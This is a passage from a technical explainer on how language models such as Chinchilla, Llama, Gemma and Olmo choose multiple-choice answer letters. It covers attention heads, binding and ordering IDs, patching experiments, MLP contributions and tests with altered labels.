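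*Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that learned an easy feature and a hard one, and needed both for the same kind of final decision. The easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the network's last internal layer, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. An analysis that kept only the directions with the most variance could discard the hard feature, even though the network depends on it.

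*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that two of the 768 dimensions in an early part of GPT-2 account for 90 per cent of the variance, but that keeping only those two destroys the model's predictions. The paper defines the importance of a direction as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. GPT-2 may be an extreme case. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in GPT-2's final layer, but reports that in other models the directions with the most variance are roughly the ones that most influence the output.

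The danger is smaller for attention scores. A score's sensitivity to the key along a direction is the query's coordinate along that direction, and Lieberum and colleagues included the queries in the decomposition. The product of two coordinates is never larger than half the sum of their squares, so a direction cannot contribute much to a score unless the queries or the keys vary noticeably along it. Many small contributions could still add up. If the right label otherwise led by 2, ten discarded directions that each added 0.2 would increase its lead to 4 and raise its share of attention from 71 to 95 per cent. The patching test suggests that the discarded directions make no such difference on ordinary questions, but this may not hold for other prompts.

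The share of variance along a direction is also an unreliable measure of how much that direction affects attention. Suppose that along one direction the keys take the values 10 and −10 and the queries 0.1 and −0.1, while along another both take the values 1 and −1. Each direction can add at most 1 to a score, but the first has far more variance and would dominate the decomposition. Training could have produced either scaling without changing the attention. The evidence that three dimensions are enough therefore comes almost entirely from the tests with reduced queries and keys, rather than from the 65 to 80 per cent of variance.

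Patching part of a vector can also go wrong the opposite way, by having an effect that the model would not produce on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a direction may combine one part that varies between prompts but has no influence on the output with another that could influence the output but normally stays constant. Patching along the combined direction uses the variation in the first part to activate the second. The intervention then appears to confirm a hypothesis about the direction, although the model normally uses a different pathway.

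One warning sign is a patch to a subspace that has a larger effect than a patch to the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an earlier case in which patching one direction in an MLP reduced the difference between two logits by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8 per cent. Chinchilla doesn't show this sign, since the three-dimensional version had the same effect as the full one. The directions also came from natural variation in the queries and keys, without training to maximise an effect.

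Interpreting the subspace is harder. Four label averages, measured from their common centre, can differ in at most three dimensions, whatever distinguishes them. For the same reason, the average activations for eleven languages in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) differ in at most ten. If the keys form four tight clusters, most of the variance between them has to fit into three dimensions, and if those clusters are roughly equidistant, they have to form a tetrahedron. The pooled data also contain four keys for every query, so the keys have more weight unless the experimenter corrects for this.

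The three dimensions and the tetrahedron therefore don't show that the keys encode an item number, because both would look the same if the keys encoded only which letter is printed. Sun and colleagues warn, in discussing their decision heads, that keys at the labels can be strongly structured simply because the labels are different tokens. The alignment of the queries with the keys in Chinchilla is more informative, because it shows that the head uses the differences between the keys to choose a label. But a query could just as well specify "the letter C" as "the third item".

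Newer methods try to decompose attention scores without relying on variance. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices that produce queries and keys into simple components and studies how pairs of these components interact.

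The method closest to the Chinchilla analysis comes from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They compare each query with a key that matches it in some chosen feature and with a key that does not, keeping other features the same as far as possible. They then average the products of the queries and keys in each case and subtract:

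$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{mismatch}\big]$$

The SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in which a match raises or lowers the score. A direction along which the keys vary for unrelated reasons should cancel out, even if its variance is large.

Lee and colleagues used this method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B Instruct, with prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes and ask which box holds a particular object. In the heads that find the box, the subspace for an object's place in the order usually had only two or three dimensions. This is more informative than finding three dimensions for four labels, because nine averages could differ in up to eight dimensions, while four can differ in at most three.

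Exchanging the coordinates of two boxes' keys within this subspace moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one, while the same exchange in random subspaces of equal size had a negligible effect. Adding a second subspace for the identity of the object still left part of the attention score unexplained.

This method would have the same ambiguity as SVD if applied to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as a match, and when the labels A to D are in their usual order, a key that matches by letter always also matches by position. Telling the two apart requires prompts in which the third option is not labeled C.

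## Whether the model stores the answer as a position in the list

The Chinchilla program assumes that a correct-letter head receives the number of the right item. Put more generally, the hypothesis is that the model holds a variable such as "third option" and gets the letter by looking up the label in that place. For a prompt $T$ with four options:

$$X = \text{place of the right option in } T, \qquad \text{output} = \text{the label at place } X \text{ in } T$$

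The model's choice of option affects the letter it outputs only through $X$. If an experimenter changes $X$ from 3 to 1 and leaves everything else alone, the model should output the first label, which is A in a list labelled A, B, C and D, and M in a list labelled M, N, O and P. If it answered A in both lists, $X$ would represent a letter rather than a position.

### Binding IDs

The idea gains support from research on *binding*, which is how a model keeps track of which things in a text belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts of this kind:

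```
Carol lives in the capital city of Peru.
David lives in the capital city of Japan.
Which city does David live in?
```

They propose that the model marks Carol and Peru with one internal tag, a *binding ID*, and David and Japan with another. To answer the question, it looks for the country with the same tag as David. The tag for pair $k$ is a vector added to the representation of the name $e$ or the country $a$:

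$$\text{name: } f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{country: } f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

If this is right, swapping the tags of the two countries should make the model give each person the other's city. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 samples, then added it to the first country and subtracted it from the second. LLaMA 30B's accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the tags of the names had the same effect, and swapping both pairs of tags brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent. Using random vectors of the same length had no effect.

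Such a tag would work in a multiple-choice question despite causal masking. The label C and the text "Mercury" can both carry the tag for the third pair, because the model can tag each one using only the text before it.

A binding ID does not record where a token stands in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the position encodings of the two names, the answers barely changed. Binding IDs also don't have to be whole numbers. Mixtures of two IDs worked as new IDs, as long as they were far enough apart for the model to distinguish them.

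Binding IDs taken from one task often worked in another. With three pairs, where chance is 33 per cent, IDs from a task about fruit gave 80 per cent accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88 per cent for that task's own IDs. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so whether models use binding IDs in multiple-choice questions has to be tested.

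### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for the part of the representation that holds the order of the items. Their prompts place seven objects in seven boxes:

```
The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, [five more pairs].
Box Z contains the
```

Dai and colleagues collected the activations at the box letters and applied PCA. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction sorted the boxes by their order in the list. They call this information the *ordering ID*. In a list that pairs each box with one object, the ordering ID is interchangeable with the binding ID.

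They then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. In the prompt above, the remaining objects were the map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of "coat", but four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat", as expected. Dai and colleagues attribute the repetition to the continuous scale, on which each place in the list covers a range of values and a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it.

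Across 1,000 prompts, each object's logit peaked at roughly the matching number of steps. The experimenters chose the step size, so the edited vectors may lie outside the model's normal range. However, adding the average difference between two places, which doesn't require choosing a step size, had a similar effect.

This is close to the intervention needed to test the hypothesis, because changing a position changed which item the model retrieved. However, the model retrieved an object in a box, not an answer label.

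### A test on multiple-choice questions

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran the test on multiple-choice questions as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They used ARC-Easy and an enlarged version of the colour-copying task, with 260 questions. Their hypothesis has two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter the model will output. To separate the variables, they patched activations from three kinds of altered prompt into a question.

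Suppose the original question has labels A to D and the right answer is D. The table gives the letter the patched model should output, depending on what the activation encodes.

| Altered prompt | Right option there | Activation carries the place | Activation carries the letter | Activation has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer moved | third, labelled C | C | C | D |
| Labels changed to E, Z, F, L | fourth, labelled L | D | L | D |
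| Both changes | third, labelled F | C | F | D |

Only the third kind of prompt separates all three possibilities. The score is the share of patches after which the model outputs the predicted letter, and Mueller and colleagues report its average over the three kinds of prompt. If the three kinds count equally, even an activation with no effect scores about 33 per cent when tested as the place variable, and so does an activation that carries only the letter.

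The comparison covers five ways of choosing what to patch. The simplest replaces the whole residual stream vector at one token. Three others learn a mask that selects among the vector's ordinary dimensions, its principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to re-express a vector as a few active features out of many). The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a 16-dimensional subspace to fit the place variable.

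The table gives the scores for the place variable as percentages. Each entry is the average over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, colours | Llama 3.1 8B, colours | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, colours | Gemma 2 2B, ARC-Easy | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Mask, ordinary dimensions | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
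| Mask, principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 54 (100) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| Mask, autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | – | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) |

The floor of 33 per cent affects how these scores can be interpreted. A score of 84 per cent could come from perfect results on the two easier kinds of prompt and 52 per cent on the third. By the same calculation, the best DAS scores imply at least 79 per cent on the third kind for Gemma and 73 per cent for Llama on the colour questions, much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four labels. Llama's whole-vector score of 68 per cent implies only that it scored at least 4 per cent on the third kind.

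Qwen is the smallest model, but its whole-vector score is the most convincing result in the table because it didn't require training a subspace. In at least one layer, copying the complete vector almost always moved the answer to the right position and hardly ever copied the other prompt's letter.

The sample behind this result is small and selective, because Mueller and colleagues kept only pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly. Qwen answered just 52 per cent of the colour questions correctly when the letters were random, and 60 per cent when the answer also moved. The public test set has only 50 colour questions, so the result describes perhaps thirty pairs in which the model answered correctly despite the unfamiliar labels.

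The letter variable was easier to find. DAS averaged between 86 and 95 per cent on it across models and question sets, and patching the whole vector reached 99 or 100 per cent in the best layer. Whole-vector patching is guaranteed to score this high in the last layer, because the vector at the final position determines the output.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition built on the benchmark, reports that non-linear methods located such variables substantially better than earlier methods. A more flexible method may recover a variable that the model stores in a curved form, but it can also more easily fit the hypothesis it was trained on.

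### Where the position is, and how it moves

Mueller and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to two tokens in each layer, the correct option's label and the final token. In Gemma's middle layers, DAS found the variable for the answer's position in the list, first at the label and then at the final token.

The variable must mean slightly different things at the answer label and at the final token. The label D normally encodes only its own position, "fourth in the list", and the experimenters looked there because they knew that D was right. At the final token, the same value has to mean that the answer is fourth.

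The successful patch at the label also suggests how the place information reaches the final position. If the patch changes the place recorded at D from fourth to third, and the model then answers C, as predicted, later tokens must have copied "third" from the label at D and passed it on, so that the final position has a query for the third item. A change in the key at D would not be enough, because a correct-letter head would still have a query for the fourth item, and D would simply match it less well.

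This fits the content gatherers in Chinchilla. The model could copy an option's place in the list from its label to the end of the option, where the content gatherers attend, and from there to the final token. Mueller and colleagues did not test the tokens in between, so their results would not show whether the information passes through the end of the option. Wong and colleagues tested tokens after the last option and could read the winning option's place there with a probe, but changing it had almost no effect.

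The position recorded at a label depends more on the letter in some models than in others. When Wong and colleagues permuted the labels and repeated their PCA, the label vectors in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were still arranged mostly in list order. The arrangement in Qwen3-8B changed substantially, which suggests that the model mixes an option's position in the list with its letter's position in the alphabet.

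### Retrieval by position and by content

More recent work on binding shows that position is only one of the signals models use to retrieve an item. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of prompts in which three possible signals lead to different answers:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
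|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the final token's vector from the second prompt into the original prompt, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector holds the position "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it holds the name Ann, which they call the *lexical* signal, the model should look up Ann in the original list and answer "ale". If it holds a pointer to the answer itself, the *reflexive* signal, the model should find "pie" in the list and answer "pie". If the vector has no effect, the answer should stay "tea".

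With 20 pairs in the list, position dominated at the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers of Gemma 2 2B, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore model the score of item $i$ as a broad hump around the stored position $i_P$ plus two sharp peaks:

$$Y_i = w_P\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

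Here $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that the lexical and reflexive signals pick out, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The width $\sigma$ depends on the position, and the two peak weights depend on where the peaks are. This formula scored 0.95 for how closely it matched the model's output, where 1 means identical probabilities. Exact position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for assuming all items were equally likely.

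The model can't use the lexical signal to find the label in a multiple-choice list, because the label comes before the answer text and so can't contain information about it. Instead, the model can use the reflexive signal. It copies a pointer from the label to the answer text and from there to the final position, then uses the pointer to find the label. In the binding tasks with this order, removing the lexical term from the formula barely reduced the score, while removing the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69 and removing the positional term lowered it to 0.67.

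Before the retrieval layer, the vector holds a pointer that the model must still match with a word in the list, not simply the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the patch with second prompts whose answer did not occur in the original prompt. Patching before the retrieval layer did not make the model output that answer, but patching one layer later did.

For four options, position should still be a useful signal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of every length from 3 to 20 in two models and found that position worked worst in the middle of the list, and that this weakness grew with list length. Position should therefore be most reliable for A and D and somewhat less reliable for B and C. In a list of ten options, the middle labels should depend more on pointers, and a model that fails to match a known answer to its letter should often choose a neighbouring letter. None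 of these studies tested that prediction on multiple-choice questions, although Mueller and colleagues published colour questions with up to ten options.

Long answer texts might have a similar effect. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the pairs, up to 10,000 tokens in all, position became almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first pair.

Other work suggests there is more than one signal. Lee and colleagues needed separate subspaces for an object's place and its identity to explain attention in their box task. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace that represents which entities are related, and reports that editing it changes the output in the same way after the text is shuffled.

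MIB's design may make position look more important than it is in ordinary prompts. Its most informative altered prompts have labels such as E, Z, F and L, which usually do not occur in the original question, so a pointer to F would have no target there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that models fall back on position when the other signals have no target.

Wong and colleagues used the same four letters in both prompts of their patching experiments, so a pointer would still work. After a label swap, the vector at the end of an option brought the old letter back. Either a pointer to the old label or a copy of the letter itself would explain this result.

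### Whether correct-letter heads read this variable

The MIB results are good evidence that Gemma, Llama and Qwen store the answer's position in the list as a variable, and that changing this variable changes the letter they output. The results do not show which components use the variable, because Mueller and colleagues patched the residual stream in the multiple-choice tests and did not measure how any head's attention changed.

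They also tested only half of the prediction that the output follows the position whatever the label. The altered prompts had unusual labels, but in the examples they give, the original question that receives the patch is labelled A to D. The model could therefore convert "third" into "C" by a learned association, without using the list. Reversing the two prompts would settle whether it does. If the question that receives the patch has the labels E, Z, F and L, looking up the third position gives F, while the learned association still gives C.

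To test whether the heads use the variable, an experimenter could change only the 16-dimensional subspace at the final token and record where the heads attend. Llama 3.1 8B would be a suitable model because its subspace has already been found with DAS. Suppose the right answer is D and the edit changes the stored list position to third. If a head's attention moves from the label D to the label C, its query depends on the variable. If the output changes to C but no head's attention to the labels moves, something else converts the position into a letter.

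In Chinchilla, the three-dimensional subspace of the correct-letter heads' queries and keys could encode a position in the list, a pointer to a letter, or a mixture of the two. The binding studies make it more plausible that these heads use position as an input, but less likely that position is their only input.

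## How the letter is copied to the output, and what the MLP layers add

A correct-letter head attends to a label, whether its query specifies a place in the list or points to a letter. The head's OV circuit then uses information from that label to raise the logit of the printed letter. In Chinchilla, this relies on MLP layers that have already processed the label.

### From the label to the logit

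Suppose the head attends to label $j$, where the residual stream, rescaled to its standard size, is $\hat r_j$. The value matrix $W_V$ compresses this vector to 128 numbers, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands them into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the final position. The unembedding matrix converts that vector into logits. Lieberum and colleagues combined these steps into one map for each head $h$:

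$$u_h(j) = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\, W_U^{ABCD}\, W_O\, W_V\, \hat r_j$$

The result is the four amounts that the head would add directly to the logits of A, B, C and D if it gave all its attention to label $j$. A head with a small direct effect on C may be attending to the wrong label, or it may be attending to C but copying very little. Because the map assumes full attention to one label, it tests only the copying.

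In a real run the head adds up these results in proportion to its attention:

$$\text{direct effect} = \sum_j a_j\, u_h(j)$$

For example, suppose full attention to any label adds 2 to the score of that label's letter and nothing to the others. With 95 per cent of the attention on C, the head adds 1.9 to C's score. With 44 per cent each on B and C and 6 per cent each on A and D, it adds 0.88 each to B and C and 0.12 each to A and D. The OV circuit is linear, so it passes on an uncertain choice without sharpening it.

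In Chinchilla, the map produces nearly the same result whichever answer is right. The correct-letter heads copy the letter they attend to, and the selection happens entirely in their attention.

### Where the letter signal at the labels comes from

The token at label C is the letter C, so a head could in principle read the letter from the token's initial vector. Lieberum and colleagues applied the map to the labels' residual stream at successive depths and found that the usable signal grows steadily through the network. A correct-letter head in layer 40 therefore has more signal to copy than it would in layer 10.

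Because the residual stream is a sum, they could also apply the map to the output of each earlier head and MLP separately. Except possibly for the first attention layer, only the MLPs contributed much, mostly those after layer 15. The contributions came from many MLPs and did not depend on which answer was right.

Lieberum and colleagues call these *symbol-binding MLPs*. These MLPs put the letter's identity into a form that the correct-letter heads can read. The name is a little misleading, because an MLP at label C has no access to the answer text and so cannot bind the letter to it.

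It is unclear why MLPs in so many layers reinforce a letter signal that is already present, and Lieberum and colleagues leave open what triggers this. One conjecture is that part of the reason is that the vector at the label is rescaled before the head reads it. If later components triple the vector's length, a letter signal of constant size becomes a third as strong in the head's input. Another conjecture is that the MLPs strengthen the signal only where the letter introduces an option, since "A" is also an ordinary English word.

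An MLP's contribution also varies between heads. It may strengthen the signal for one correct-letter head and do little for another, which means that the heads do not all read the letter from the same subspace. If an experimenter erased the directions that L40 H62 reads, other heads might still be able to read the letter at the label. The decomposition involves no intervention, so it does not measure how much worse Chinchilla would do without these MLPs.

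### How many dimensions the values need

Three components account for 80 to 90 per cent of the variance in the values of the correct-letter heads, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for the queries and keys. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average from the queries and keys but not from the values. Anything the four values share therefore counts towards their total, although it cannot favour one letter over another. For example, if each value were the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a different vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the shared vector alone would account for 90 per cent of the total.

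The evidence that three dimensions are enough is also narrower for the values. Reducing the values to three dimensions hardly changed the heads' direct effects, but the patching test of total effects used the full-size values. The reduced values work badly when the labels are not A to D.

Even the full OV matrix can transmit at most 128 independent directions, because the value has only 128 numbers. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this limit might prevent a correct-letter head from copying other labels. But the 26 single capital letters can differ in at most 25 directions, so for them the limit would matter only if the head used most of its capacity for something else.

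The output of L17 H24 in Llama has a similar structure. Sun and colleagues found that three directions account for 84.5 per cent of the variance in this head's output, and that the outputs cluster near the corners of a tetrahedron, one corner for each option. Replacing only the part of the output along these three directions restored many of the correct answers that the model had changed because of a persuasive passage. Replacing the rest of the output had little effect.

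When the passage succeeded, the output jumped from one corner to another. Since the OV circuit is linear, evenly divided attention would have produced an output between the corners. The jump suggests that the head's attention moved almost completely from one option to the other.

### MLP layers that favour particular letters

MLPs also act at the final position, where they make up 13 of the 45 components with the largest direct effects in Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues found that most of these MLPs contribute strongly to one or two letters when those letters are correct, but add little or even do harm for the other letters.

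Like the single-letter heads, these MLPs may combine a fixed preference, which does not help the model choose, with a small response to the correct answer. The published averages do not show how much each of these contributes to an MLP's effect.

An MLP at the final position can act only on what the attention heads have brought there. It could strengthen a letter the heads have written, or convert "third option" into C without a lookup. The measurements do not distinguish these possibilities.

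Lieberum and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the MLPs may share a general function through superposition across layers, as the single-letter heads may also do. More broadly, they conclude that good performance on a benchmark may come from a mixture of general and specialised components.

Treating each MLP as a single unit hides much of what it does. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

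$$\text{mlp}(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $g_i(x)$ is how active neuron $i$ is and $w_i$ is the fixed vector that it writes. A net effect of 0.1 might come from a thousand neurons that each add 0.0001, or from one neuron that adds 2 and another that subtracts 1.9. Similarly, an MLP that favours B and C may contain separate neurons for the two letters, which are never active on the same question.

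Individual neurons may not be the right unit either, because one neuron can help represent several features. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined how the neurons in a model's final MLP layer change when an attention head is removed. In one example, the 1,000 neurons that changed most accounted for only about half of the total change. A search for a few neurons that represent answer letters could therefore miss much of an MLP's effect, although nobody has made this measurement for answer letters in Chinchilla.

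### Why the MLPs in Olmo look different

Wiegreffe and colleagues give the MLPs a different role. They projected the combined output of each layer's attention heads, and the output of its MLP, onto the vocabulary of Olmo 0724 7B Instruct. At layer 29, both sharply raised the scores of the answer letters, but the MLP raised all four by about the same amount. The correct letter's lead came from attention in layers 26, 27 and 29, even though the attention part of each layer has half as many parameters as the MLP (about 67 million against 135 million).

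This seems to contradict the Chinchilla result, where some MLPs clearly favour particular letters. But much of the difference could come from how the two groups measured the effects.

Lieberum and colleagues used a baseline that excludes components raising all four letters equally, so their selection would have missed the kind of MLP that Wiegreffe and colleagues describe.

Averaging could hide the opposite pattern in Olmo, because the main curves for its MLPs pool questions with different correct letters. If each of four letters is correct equally often, an MLP that always adds 1 to the logit of C raises the logits of both the correct letter and each wrong letter by 0.25 on average. An MLP that adds 0.25 to every letter's logit produces the same averages. If Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the letters only after averaging, strong preferences for particular letters could have cancelled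 out.

Solved examples may also matter, since only Olmo's prompts included them. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that these examples raise the logits of all the answer letters in Olmo's last three layers, so part of the MLPs' effect there may come from the examples.

The models may still really differ, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters. To find out, one could use prompts without solved examples and calculate the net effect of each MLP in Olmo separately for questions whose answer is A, B, C or D. If the MLPs still showed no preferences, the models would probably differ.

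Making all the answer letters more likely and choosing the correct one are separate abilities. Chinchilla's smaller versions, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, can do only the first. On the synthetic task in which the prompt supplies the answer, their average loss matches that of a model that gives each letter a probability of 25 per cent.

The two abilities may also develop at different depths. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) argue this in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, based on experiments on four open models. They used a *tuned lens*, which is vocabulary projection with an additional learned transformation for each layer. On MMLU, the four letters became the top predictions within the first half of the network, and the top-ranked letter then changed repeatedly in later layers.

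Gupta and colleagues checked this by taking the vector at the final position from a task whose answers are "positive" and "negative" and patching it into an MMLU question at the same layer. When they patched early layers, Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter. When they patched layers after a transition layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". This shows when the set of possible answers becomes fixed at the final position. It is weaker evidence that the letters have already been gathered in the early layers, because attention in later layers can read the MMLU prompt again after an early patch. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of attention and the MLPs.

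### Whether attention matters more than the MLPs

Patching experiments generally show larger effects for attention than for MLP layers. When Sun and colleagues replaced components one at a time to undo the effect of a persuasive passage, MLP layers mattered much less than the one or two strongest heads in all four models. The cut-down version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also answered MMLU questions well without any MLPs after layer 17, so those MLPs do not seem necessary for choosing the letter.

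But the MLPs can have a large combined effect even if patching any one of them has a small effect. Suppose that ten MLPs each strengthen whatever letter a decision head has written. Replacing the head's output changes which letter all ten strengthen, while replacing one MLP's output leaves the head and the other nine unchanged. The head would look far more important than the MLPs, although most of the final logit might come from them.

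The balance between attention heads and MLPs can also be very different in other tasks. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies cases in which a model writes the wrong sign in a mathematical answer. When the model got the sign of a determinant wrong, the wrong sign led the correct one by 5.19 logits on average. Removing one attention head's output reduced this lead by 0.17 and corrected none of 147 answers. Even the best single head had less than 7 per cent of the combined effect of the MLPs. In Gemma, some late heads had no direct effect on the sign but still influenced it through later MLPs.

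Attention heads probably contribute more than MLP layers on multiple-choice questions because the letter is printed in the prompt and the model has to retrieve it. But this comparison usually covers only the final position. If the symbol-binding MLPs make the letter easier to read at the label, a direct-effect calculation at the final position attributes their effect to the head that copies the letter.

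### What happens after the letter is written

The amplification heads in Chinchilla may strengthen the letter after the correct-letter heads have written it. A head can do this if it attends to the final token and its OV circuit adds to the letter signal already there. If it adds back 30 per cent of each letter's logit, a 2-logit lead grows to 2.6. The head has no information of its own about the answer, so it would strengthen a wrong letter just as much.

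The evidence that amplification heads amplify the letter remains indirect. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* also reports many late heads in Llama models that attend mainly to the last few tokens, so the attention pattern is not unique to Chinchilla. A proper test would use path patching to change only what the amplification heads receive from the correct-letter heads. If the amplification heads do amplify the letter, their contributions should change when that input changes.

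There is better evidence that the layers after layer 24 in Olmo widen the gap between the letters. They raise the chosen letter's score and, based on the patching results, seem to lower the others slightly. The chosen letter ends up with nearly all the probability only when the prompt includes solved examples, but Olmo's accuracy is similar without them. The last layers therefore seem to affect the model's confidence more than its choice.

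Other late components may reduce that confidence. Lieberum and colleagues raised this calibration hypothesis for Chinchilla, but it is untested. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in factual recall, where late MLPs lower the logit of the most likely token.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* describes how neurons may compensate for a missing head. In most of the models examined, the neurons that compensate most normally suppress the prediction, and they suppress it less when the head is missing. If the same happens with answer letters, removing a correct-letter head would weaken the prediction of that letter by less than the head's direct effect suggests.

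*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons that improve predictions by adjusting the model's confidence. One of them, in Pythia 410M, makes the model less confident by pushing its output towards how often each token generally occurs. This differs from lowering only the leading letter, and the paper's examples do not involve answer labels.

A component can reduce the model's confidence without changing the direct effect on any letter. If it lengthens the final vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores, the last rescaling shrinks every logit. Lengthening the vector by 25 per cent would reduce a lead of 4 over each other letter to 3.2. The answer would stay the same, but the leading letter's share of the probability among the four would fall from 95 to 89 per cent. Direct effects calculated with a fixed RMS, as in Chinchilla, would miss this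 effect.

Some of Olmo's behaviour is consistent with calibration. In the base 7B model, the last two layers reduce the correct letter's score on the question sets where the model is less accurate. However, vocabulary projection cannot show whether a component in those layers counteracts a strong letter or whether the earlier layers supplied a weaker signal. An experimenter could test for dampening in Chinchilla by patching L40 H62 while holding one later component at a time at its original output. If the total effect increased, that component had been dampening the letter.

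## What happens when the labels are random letters or numbers

Changing the labels can show whether a correct-letter head's query specifies a position or a letter, which is unclear when the labels are A to D in order because C is always third. If the planets stay in the same order but the labels are O, E, B and P, a query for the third position should still match the third label, now B, while a query for the letter C should match none of the four.

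A feature that encodes only list position should work with any labels, but one that encodes only the letter should fail once the labels are no longer A to D. The letter feature could even lead the head to the wrong option. For example, if the second option is correct but is labelled E, and the third is labelled B, a query for the letter B would match the third label, while a query for second place would match E. A head that uses both features should do worse with new labels but still better than chance.

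### Chinchilla with altered prompts

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three-dimensional subspace of the correct-letter heads encodes the Nth item in a list, and altered their prompts in five ways to test this. Three of the changes replaced the labels:

- random capitals, such as O, E, B and P
- random capitals in alphabetical order, such as M, N, O and P
- the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4

The other two kept the labels A to D. One replaced the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons, and the other removed the opening sentence, which introduces a knowledgeable AI that answers multiple-choice questions on the topic.

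For each version, the researchers repeated the test of imposing one question's reduced attention pattern on another question. The three dimensions still came from questions labelled A to D, so the test shows whether a subspace fitted to those letters also contains what the heads use for other labels.

They describe the results by the share of the loss that the patch recovers. They give no formula, but a natural definition is

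$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{L_{\text{unrelated}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{unrelated}} - L_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

Each $L$ is an average negative log probability. $L_{\text{unpatched}}$ is the model's ordinary loss on the question that supplies the attention pattern. $L_{\text{unrelated}}$ is the loss from the same unpatched run on the letter that is correct in an unrelated question. $L_{\text{patched}}$ is the patched model's loss on the letter that was correct in the supplying question. If the three losses are 0.8, 2.8 and 2.0, the patch recovers 0.8 of a possible 2.0, or 40 per cent. In probabilities, the patch raises the correct letter from about 6 to about 14 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the unpatched model.

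Changing the line breaks or the announcement that a quiz follows made no significant difference, so the subspace evidently does not depend on either. When the labels were random capital letters, the reduced queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that part of the subspace generalises to other letters and part is specific to A to D.

The result fits neither a pure position feature, which should have worked as well as before, nor a pure letter feature, which should have recovered almost nothing. The recovered share, a third to a half of the whole loss, is harder to interpret. Patching the correct-letter heads alone does not restore the model's full performance even with ordinary labels, so the patch may have recovered a larger share of what these heads can transfer. The heads may also use directions for other letters that lie outside the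 three-dimensional subspace. In that case, the subspace would fail on new labels, but the heads might still work.

The alphabetical version could have shown whether a familiar sequence helps. The labels M, N, O and P are as unusual as O, E, B and P, but a model that has read M and N can predict O. Lieberum and colleagues discuss random capitals as a group and draw no conclusion from the difference.

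### Why the number test is hard to interpret

When the labels were numbers, Chinchilla did poorly even without a patch, and the correct-letter heads did not seem to contribute to its correct answers. This result is little evidence about the subspace, because an attention pattern cannot transfer a correct choice that the model did not make.

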